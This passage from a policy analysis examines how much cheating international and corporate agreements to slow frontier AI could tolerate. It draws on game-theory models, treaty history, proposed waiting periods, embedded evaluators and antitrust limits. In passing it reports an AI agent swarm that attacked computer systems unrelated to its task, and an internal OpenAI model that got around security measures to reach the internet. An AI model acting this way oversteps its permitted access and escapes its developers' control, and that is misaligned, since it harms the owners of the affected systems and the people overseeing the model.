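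Stafford and Trager also test what happens if the laggard can do research in secret and the leader cannot check. The deal still holds in some cases, for example if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research is then not worth the expense and risk. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would never offer the deal. The faster AI advances, the harder it is to believe that the breakthrough is far off. The deal can also survive in a separate version where the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, but neither version covers secrecy on both sides at once. They suggest that a little cheating might help, because laggards may be more willing to join an agreement that leaves them room to cheat slightly.

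Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts simply banned other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Those countries objected, and from 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Some of the others had an ally's nuclear protection, so they had less need for their own weapons. Stafford and Trager also cite studies finding that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

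A similar deal with C would have to avoid helping or alarming A. The leader can safely give C any technology that is at least 12 months old, since A already has its equivalent. But A wants to stay 3 months ahead of C, and it may want another 6 months in case C cheats at half the normal pace for a year. C would then have to stay at least 9 months behind A, or 21 months behind the leader. C starts 24 months behind the leader, so the leader can share only 3 months of progress. In the model, the leader keeps making discoveries and so always has older technology to share, but a leader that has halted development would soon run out.

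Access to AI services would last longer. MIRI proposes letting countries that join use the members' data centers for beneficial purposes, and the members could withdraw this access if a country cheated. C would gain from AI without learning how to build it. Given the evidence of copying, though, the leader would be wise to offer C only models no better than A's own.

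## Several states that are nearly equal

A near-peer is a rival whose lag is about equal to, or shorter than, the time it takes to detect and answer cheating. Suppose the leader has two near-peers, E and F, each 4 months behind. With a reserve of 3 months, the leader's margin against each is 1 month. At a closing speed of 0.5, detection and response together can take at most 2 months.

Better inspectors alone could not meet that limit. In the running example the response takes 4 months, so E would gain 2 months even if the leader discovered its project on the first day. The leader would need a response prepared in advance that it could carry out within weeks. This case may not be hypothetical, since CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 lags by 4 months on cyber tasks.

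### A margin for every pair

When states are this close, the followers have as much to fear from cheating as the leader does, and each will check whether the agreement protects it against every other member. A state that is behind has a negative lead, and its reserve, the furthest behind it is willing to fall, is also negative. Suppose E and F would each accept being 6 months behind the leader and 2 months behind each other. The table shows the resulting margins.

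| | If the leader cheats | If E cheats | If F cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's margin | – | 1 month | 1 month |
| E's margin | 2 months | – | 2 months |
| F's margin | 2 months | 2 months | – |

Three states have six margins between them, and five have twenty. Here too, the limits also depend on closing speed. If the leader had enough chips to run a covert project at the frontier's normal pace, it would use up E's margin in 2 months. F, at half that pace, would take 4 months.

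Cheating by one near-peer changes the position of all the others. Rival A gained 6 months by cheating for 12 months and was still second. If E does the same, it ends up 2 months ahead of the leader and 6 months ahead of F. The leader drops from first to second and F from joint second to third, although both kept their promises.

The leader's response can then do further damage. If the leader restarts development at the normal pace, after 2 months it will be 6 months ahead of F. That is the largest lead F will accept, so F will probably restart as well.

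All six margins have to hold, because any member can leave. Suppose F has a border dispute with E and refuses to fall more than half a month behind it. Inspectors then have 1 month to find and stop a project in E, and E will probably insist that everyone else accept the same inspections, so the least tolerant member sets the standard for the whole group. Leaving F out would be worse, since F could then develop AI at full speed and use up the leader's margin in a month. The leader might do better to reassure F, for example by promising it a copy of the leader's best model if E ever cheats. Handing over the model would end the leader's 4-month lead over F.

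### How large a lead has to be to matter

Two exactly equal states have no lead to protect, so the cheating they can tolerate depends on how far ahead a cheater must get before it can do serious harm. Gan calculates a critical response window of 6.89 months in the paper's main example. If states have less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from cooperating. Equal states can therefore sustain an agreement only if a cheater would need a lead at least that long to gain a decisive advantage.

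Nobody knows how long a lead must be to be decisive. Faster AI progress probably shortens the lead required, just as it shortens the leader's margin, so equal countries that could make an agreement today may soon be unable to.

Nearly equal competitors may still restrain themselves if they fear disaster enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the cooperative outcome, tied firms advance only as fast as safety research does. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, which limits what the first can gain.

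Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety. By the paper's formula, racing forever is worth more than keeping pace forever only if racing carries less than about a 10 percent chance of disaster per year. At low levels of risk the firms always race, and at high levels they always keep pace. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do, so fear of disaster may not be enough to stop them from racing.

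Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Nearly equal states would therefore need to detect each other's hidden progress quickly, even if both dread a disaster.

### Cooperation among *n* equals

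A standard game from economics shows what happens as the number of equal players grows. In each round, each of *n* players either contributes 1 to a common pool or cheats by contributing nothing. The pool is multiplied by *r*, which is between 1 and *n*, and all the players share it equally. For AI, contributing would mean restraint, and the pool would be the resulting safety.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) explains that a player gets back only *r*/*n* of its own contribution, so cheating always yields more in a single round. But if everyone contributes, everyone gains *r* − 1. A lone cheater gets *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*, its share of what the others put in.

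Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and all the players stop contributing for good after anyone cheats. The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Contributing forever is worth (*r* − 1)/(1 − δ), while cheating brings one good round and then nothing. Cooperation holds if

(*r* − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)).

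A round is the time the other states take to detect cheating and respond, during which the cheater can profit. The last column of the table assumes that governments value a benefit next year half as much as the same benefit now. That is a steep discount, but a government might apply it if it thought the agreement could soon collapse or stop mattering.

| Players | Smallest δ that supports cooperation (*r* = 1.5) | Longest detection and response |
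|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 19 months |
| 3 | 0.50 | 12 months |
| 5 | 0.58 | 9 months |
| 10 | 0.63 | 8 months |
| Very many | 0.67 | 7 months |

Adding a third player shortens the time available by 7 months, by far the largest reduction from any single added player. Going from five players to ten shortens it by little more than one month.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that *r* stays the same as the group grows, so that more players divide the benefit of each contribution. Safety may work differently, because if one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, all the others benefit in full, however many there are. Suppose every player received 0.75 from each contribution regardless of the size of the group, as two players do when *r* is 1.5. With five players, *r* would then be 3.75 and the threshold would fall from 0.58 to 0.08, so larger groups would find it easier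 to cooperate.

The opposite holds if a single cheater can spoil the result for everyone. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyzes such groups when members know each other's past behavior only from records with occasional errors. Suppose full cooperation is worth 1 to each player, and a player who cooperates while someone else cheats loses 2. By the paper's formula, pairs can cooperate if the extra gain from cheating is less than 0.67, but groups of five can only if it is less than 0.19. The model draws its groups from a large population of strangers, so it is a loose guide to a few governments that watch each other constantly.

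The threat to stop cooperating forever is also hard to believe, since it punishes every innocent player along with the guilty one. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) studies milder, "generous" strategies, under which a player accepts more than its share of the losses when cooperation slips. With *r* at 1.5, these strategies need a discount factor of 0.33 for two players, the same as the permanent threat does, but 0.85 for five. Under the table's assumptions, five states using them would have less than 3 months to detect and answer cheating, while two would still have 19 months.

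The simple threshold has two further gaps, because it assumes that everyone sees who cheated by the end of the round and that there will always be another round. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the one before. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated game in which each side could attack out of fear of the other. War broke out in every game with a known end. Adding a third player delayed war slightly, but peace lasted only half a period on average. Language models are poor stand-ins for governments, but the reasoning about a last round does not depend on them. A fixed end date can protect a leader whose rival cannot catch up before then, but among equals it gives everyone a reason to cheat shortly before it. If a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within a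 single round, nobody could punish it in the next.

### Whether near-peers make cheating less rewarding

Having several nearly equal states could also discourage cheating, because a state that wants to dominate has to get ahead of all the others, and they can combine against it.

Suppose a decisive lead is 6 months. If F were E's only competitor, E would need to cheat for 12 months to get that far ahead. If E also had to get 6 months ahead of the leader, it would need 20 months, because it would first have to make up its 4-month lag. With the running example's detection and response times, the chance of stopping E in time is about 63 percent if it faces only F and 86 percent if it also faces the leader. Both are well above the 32 percent that is enough to deter cheating under Gan's payoffs.

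Those percentages also show that the reserve may be too strict. The same inspectors have no chance of keeping E from using up the leader's 1-month margin. A leader that objects only to being dominated, and could tolerate being second for a while, might accept an agreement that fails the one-rival rule.

But E's task became harder because the leader started ahead, not because E had more competitors. If five states start level and four of them halt, the fifth pulls away from all four as fast as it would from one. Additional equal rivals slow a cheater down only if they can act together after they discover the cheating.

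Pooling their work could make a large difference, for the same reason that it helped trailing states to cheat. Suppose the cheater is 6 months ahead when the others find out, and everyone then develops AI openly. A single state of equal strength would work at the cheater's pace and never catch up through its own research. Two that pooled their chips would work about 1.41 times as fast, by the square root rule, and catch up in 14 or 15 months. Four would catch up in 6 months. These figures leave out the losses from working together and assume that the cheater's better models do not speed up its research. If those models do speed it up, the coalition might never catch up. The cheater could also break up the coalition by offering one member a share of what it had.

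A temporary lead may not be worth much. An article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than earlier weapons did, so the only lasting way to win a military race in AI is to disable the competitor permanently. That could mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. A cheater with four near-peers would have to disable all four, and some might have nuclear weapons.

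Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the closer a race is, the more sense a truce makes. They imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone who starts near the finish line should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. If their example had five equal runners instead of two, each runner's chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, and the case for a truce would be stronger.

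They add that a small advantage is worth little near a tie, but each further step may be worth more than the last. On this view, a leader can tolerate brief cheating by a near-peer but not a long-running project. The footrace analogy explains why equals would want an agreement, but it is less useful for judging whether they would keep it, because a competitor has a strong reason to continue once its rivals have stopped.

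Inspection can reduce that temptation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes an agreement more stable, because a state that breaks it cannot build a large lead before the others notice. The paper assumes two main states or blocs. With more than two, the argument still applies to a state that cheats alone, but the lead that state could build would depend on how quickly the others agreed on a response.

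None of this reassures a state that mainly fears a catastrophe from E's project.

### Two nuclear peers

American strategists have argued since 2023 about how much more strength the United States needs when it faces a second near-peer. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. But that October a bipartisan commission on strategic posture told Congress that the United States had to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and recommended a nuclear force that was larger, differently composed, or both.

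How many nuclear weapons the United States needs to face both Russia and China depends largely on what the weapons are for. If they are meant to destroy enemy missiles before launch, every new Chinese silo is another target, and the United States needs enough weapons to cover both countries' missiles. If they are meant to survive an attack and be used to retaliate, the submarines that deter Russia also deter China. The United States would then need extra weapons mainly to have enough left to deter one country after fighting the other.

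A lead in AI protects the leader from every rival that cheats separately, because the same months of lead apply to each one. The leader's capacity to respond has to be divided among them, so a leader busy with one rival may have too little left for another. A leader with several near-peers therefore needs more capacity to respond than a leader with one, even if its lead is adequate.

A second peer can also undermine an agreement with the first. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. In 2020 the United States tried to bring China into its talks with Russia on extending the treaty, but China refused because its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, many Americans thought a limit designed for Russia alone no longer made sense.

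### The ranking in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 formalized the ranking of five naval powers by limiting their tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. They therefore thought Japan could defend itself with 70 percent, which would make the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as its own, but not with 60 percent, which would make it 1.67 times as strong. Japan accepted 60 after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. American codebreakers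 had also read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that it would settle.

The treaty had no inspectors, but foreign naval attachés could watch the shipyards, so an outright violation would have been easy to notice. The powers competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. When the London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap, France and Italy stayed out of its main limits, largely because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. The other three of the five powers dealt with this through an escalator clause, which let any of them build more if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it and let the other two increase their own fleets in proportion.

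In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the leading navies. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had accepted third place for almost 15 years in return for compensation, at a time when moderate governments in Tokyo wanted good relations with the other powers.

### Who would accept second or third place

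Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expect China to refuse to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to hold back China's progress, which they call "throttling", to bring about a deal that restrains both sides.

Their earlier essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), warns that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with an unassailable advantage, and that a state falling behind might attack first while it still could. It proposes that the United States and China merge two of their best AI companies into a joint lab, keep it ahead of every other lab in the world, and divide the compute for running its models roughly equally.

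This reasoning applies at least as well to a third or fourth power, which would have to fear two stronger states instead of one. If the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, an equal split would give each of them 45 percent and leave 10 percent for everyone else. The plan would preserve the balance between the two by keeping everyone else permanently behind.

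China can refuse the agreement because it is close enough to race. A state 24 months behind can't, and may settle for access to AI services. But F, only 4 months behind, could also refuse, so the leader would have to give it an equal share too. Dividing the world's compute equally among four powers would cut the American share from about 75 percent to 25, which no American government is likely to offer. Threats also work less well when there are several near-peers, because if the leader throttled E, F would move ahead of E without having promised anything.

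National Institute for Public Policy (2026) gives a very different account of China's motives. It argues that Beijing strongly favors arms control for AI because it knows it is behind in important areas and intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. If so, China might sign even a deal that left it second, and the leader could not judge from China's signature whether it would comply. The evidence is mainly an analogy with Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. But a leader does not have to decide which account is right if its inspectors can catch a cheating rival fast enough to protect it.

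An agreement could avoid ranking its members. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and any country that showed them would have to slow down or pause. This limit resembles the common upper limit that Japan wanted. Every state could advance as far as the limit, so none would have to accept permanent second place.

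The limit would also let E and F catch up legally. Once the leader reached it and stopped, they could draw level in 4 months at the frontier's normal pace. From then on the leader would have no lead to absorb cheating, and its safety would depend on how large a lead a cheater needed and how quickly the others could act.

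## Competing firms and the states that host them

Governments would sign an AI agreement, but companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers it would restrict. A leading company's closest rivals are often in its own country, so an American company has at least as much reason to watch other American companies as to watch China. Each government would have to answer for all its companies, though it might not know what each one was doing.

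### Who cheats whom

A company may break its government's rules and hide it. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Western export controls banned such sales, so the company told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. It had delivered the first ones by 1983. A former employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it in late 1985, and Japanese police made arrests in 1987. The Soviet Union kept the machines, and Japan's government had to deal with an angry US Congress even though it had not planned the sale.

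A state may also use a company as cover. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague, with secret support from the German navy. The office designed submarines for other countries, including one built in Finland that became the prototype for a German class. In June 1935, days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, the German navy commissioned its first new submarine.

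In the last case, companies agree among themselves to slow down and one secretly keeps going. No state has broken a promise, and no state has to respond unless a law backs the agreement.

A leader that finds a covert project inside a company in rival A may not know whether the company deceived A's government or the government is behind the project. An honest government could probably close the project faster than anyone else, but a dishonest one would use the warning to hide it better. The leader can handle both cases by setting a deadline. In the running example, detection and response take 6 months less than the limit, so the leader can give A's government 6 months to act before starting its own response. Rival B is only 6 months behind the leader, so the limit has already passed by the time the leader discovers a project there, which leaves no time to ask B's government to act first.

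The risk of cheating rises with the number of companies, as it does with the number of states. If each of five companies has a 5 percent chance per year of secretly breaking the rules, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent, and other states may blame the government even if it is honest. A dishonest government could also split a project among several companies so that each stays below the limit for declaring its work, or move part of it to a foreign subsidiary. Inspectors would have to count the parts together, as they would for a coalition of states.

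### Amodei's three steps

The most detailed plan from a company comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

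The first step in the plan is to place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each frontier company. With roughly the access of an employee, they would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify. The steps need not come in that order.

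The order matters for cheating, though. Evaluators who are already at work when companies or states agree on a limit would shorten the detection delay from the first day, but only in the companies that let them in. A Chinese company would be outside the first two steps, as would an American company's project in a country that had not joined.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

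The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

### How much cheating a waiting period could survive

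A company that skipped the wait and used a new model at once would gain only the difference in research speed between the new model and the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times. If a new model raised that to 2 times, a company that skipped the wait would work about 18 percent faster than one that waited, and would gain 11 days over a 60-day wait or 16 days over a 90-day one.

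A single breach therefore gains a company little unless the companies are only weeks apart. But a company could repeat the breach with every new model. The one-rival rule still applies, except that the honest leader has slowed down instead of halting, so the closing speed is only the cheater's extra pace, which would be about 0.2 at present. It might reach 0.5 once AI does most of the research, if each new model then makes research 50% faster. The table gives the longest that detection and response can take together if a leading company only wants to keep first place.

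| Lead over the next company | Closing speed 0.2 | Closing speed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 weeks | 7 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months |

A company three months ahead could tolerate a good deal of cheating today. One two weeks ahead would need to discover the cheating and respond within a month or two, and a response involving lawyers or a regulator could take longer than that by itself.

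Lifland's modeling suggests how much a company could gain by cheating undetected. A 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would add about 2 months to the time needed to reach AI that matches the best human researchers, and about 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A company that secretly ignored the wait while an equally advanced competitor obeyed it would reach those points earlier by roughly the same amounts. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could change which of them leads. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison holds even if they are too high by half.

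A waiting period should be easier to check than a ban on secret data centers, because inspectors already know where the company is. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact numbers. The company could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later 90. To stop companies from avoiding the wait through a series of small updates, the rule would compare each version with the last one that had completed its wait.

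A hash cannot reveal a model version that the company never registered. Embedded evaluators would probably notice if thousands of engineers started working with an unregistered model, but they might miss a dozen researchers who could produce much of the gain by using it for the most valuable experiments.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also tested how much one company can do alone. In late November, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race between companies so close together. By that measure, Anthropic gave up half of a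 three-month lead with the six-week delay.

Lifland's modeling, by contrast, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the modeled figure is right, about 94 percent of the six weeks is lost.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep using the models they have and looking for better methods, and chips set aside for the training run can presumably do other work in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find the same effect in waiting periods, because a company that cannot use its newest model continues with one that is only slightly worse. Even so, a short wait that recurs with every model causes a longer delay than a single late training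 run. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over research, would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks.

Competition does little to explain why the delay is only 2 to 3 days. Competitors do limit how much delay any one company can achieve by holding back. If Anthropic stopped all research while its nearest competitor was six weeks behind and kept going, the competitor would reach the dangerous level six weeks later than Anthropic would have, even if Anthropic stopped for a year. With a competitor two weeks behind, the limit would be two weeks. But 2 to 3 days is far below either limit, so the delay would probably have been almost as short if Anthropic had no competitors.

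Even if a six-week delay hardly slows a company's research, the company can lose customers because its next product comes out late. It can also use the time to protect its models from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that such delays hurt them competitively. So companies will sometimes slow down, at least by a few weeks, without a guarantee that others will do the same.

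Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause in training is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An evaluator who could see the company's earlier training schedule could settle the question, which is a good reason to have an evaluator in place before a company promises to slow down.

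### Why companies cannot simply agree

If restraint by one company achieves so little, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to bring out better products more slowly looks much like a cartel. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for not competing.

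Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on public remarks such as Amodei's statement that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and the statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that OpenAI would not wait for one. Such remarks alone may not prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to the meetings and exchanges of schedules that would make it possible to check a joint slowdown.

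If the companies cannot legally agree on a pace, they also cannot agree in advance how to respond when one of them exceeds it, which affects how much cheating they could tolerate. Each would have to respond alone, most likely by speeding up. Each company may still legally slow down on its own, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, as it has for companies that join certain voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

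Competitors have had trouble agreeing even to test each other's products. The Information reported one attempt in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that story, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding deal earlier in 2026. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and dangers and promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

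The deal would have done little to detect cheating on a slowdown even if they had signed it. It covered only models already on sale, but a company that broke a waiting period would do so with an unreleased model. Its competitor would see that model only when customers did, after the company had already benefited from its secret advantage. Giving the competitor earlier access would solve this problem, but it would also reveal the research the company was trying to protect. An independent evaluator can examine unreleased models with less risk of exposing that research.

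The companies continued to talk in other ways. In September OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lotz reports that in November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

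### The White House accord and the critics of self-policing

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

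These measures concern how companies check themselves, and a company could carry out all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help a later agreement if independent auditors become familiar with the companies' records. Amodei sees the accord as support for something like embedded evaluators.

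Progress on Amodei's third step has been mixed. The White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump did not want to cooperate with China on AI safety more broadly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that the industry can police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have these supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have neither a government mandate nor the threat of fines behind them.

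Paying the evaluators is the other difficulty. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the company employees they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

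If the critics are right, a company that decided to cheat could first restrict what its evaluators see, making detection least likely when it matters most. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's October assessment show that a company can already control what the public learns. Evaluators could still provide some protection by resigning in public, which competitors would treat as a warning. But competitors would not learn from it what the company had done, and they might respond by racing.

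Amodei's November outline answers part of this criticism, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous training. It doesn't address Karpf's suspicion that the proposals all favor Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require. But whether the rules are legally binding matters more than the motives behind them. A company three months ahead could lose a few weeks and stay ahead, so it might safely rely on voluntary evaluators for a while, but a company two weeks ahead needs evaluators that its competitor can't dismiss.

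### Whether a state's lead makes it lenient

A government doesn't fall behind other states when one of its companies overtakes another, so it can tolerate more cheating between them than the companies can. It worries instead that rules for its own companies might let a foreign rival catch up.

Any time American companies lose to those rules reduces the margin that covers foreign cheating. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Keeping 3 months in reserve leaves a margin of 3 to 9 months. If China did not slow down, a waiting period that delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months would use up all of a 3-month margin, but would leave at least 4 months of a 9-month margin to cover stolen models or smuggled chips. The lead might shrink by less if delaying American releases also slowed Chinese copying.

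On this reasoning, a longer lead should make a government stricter with its own companies, because it can slow them down without falling behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei makes this argument about the United States, which he says is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland agrees with slowing down but disagrees about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two for safety research. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, and that the American lead is much too short to provide them without an agreement with China.

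An agreement changes a government's incentive to police its own companies. If an American company secretly breaks the agreement, the American lead grows, so a government that cares only about its lead has a reason not to look too closely. Beijing would know this and would be foolish to rely on American regulators alone, as Washington would be to rely on Chinese ones. Each side would want its own inspectors, or ones it trusted, inside the other's companies.

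A government that fears a catastrophe has the opposite incentive, because its own leading company is likely to reach a dangerous level of capability first, which makes that company's cheating the most urgent to stop. In late 2026 the United States was ahead of China but still relied on its companies' promises. Its lead gave the government room to adopt stricter rules, but was not enough to make it do so.

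## More inspectors, more disclosure and shared punishment

Additional states make an agreement harder to police, but they can also help to police it. Each has its own satellites, spies and customs records, and may notice a covert project that the leader has missed. Suppose three states are watching rival A, and each has a 50 percent chance of discovering a covert project in time. If their detections are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

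Three observers also find the project sooner than one. In the running example, the leader alone takes 8 months on average, and two more observers as good as the leader would cut that to about 2.7 months. This would help most against rival B, whose project has to be discovered within 2 months. The chance of discovering it in time would rise from 22 to 53 percent, which is enough to deter B under the payoffs Gan assumes.

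### Shared sources and kept secrets

Allies often get information from the same source, such as one satellite company or one defector. Suppose part of each state's 50 percent comes from a source that all three share, which has a 30 percent chance of revealing the project. The combined chance falls from 87.5 to 74 percent, because all three states are affected when the shared source fails. If the leader's two partners also keep half of their own discoveries to themselves, the leader's chance of hearing about the project drops to 63 percent, only 13 percentage points more than its chance alone.

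The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons program that employed about 40,000 people. Several Western intelligence services were watching the country, but none of them learned the program's true size until defectors described it.

A state that finds evidence may also have good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing it can show the cheater how to hide better next time, or weaken other states' reasons to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) relates this "disclosure dilemma" to earlier work by Carnegie and Carson. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France jointly revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which American officials said they had known about for several years. For a state that relies on such a partner for evidence, the detection delay lasts until the partner shares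 what it knows.

The most useful partner is therefore one with a source of information that nobody else has. Dutch officials know where chipmaking machines go and Taiwanese officials know where chips go, so either would probably add more than another government that buys the same satellite pictures as everyone else.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

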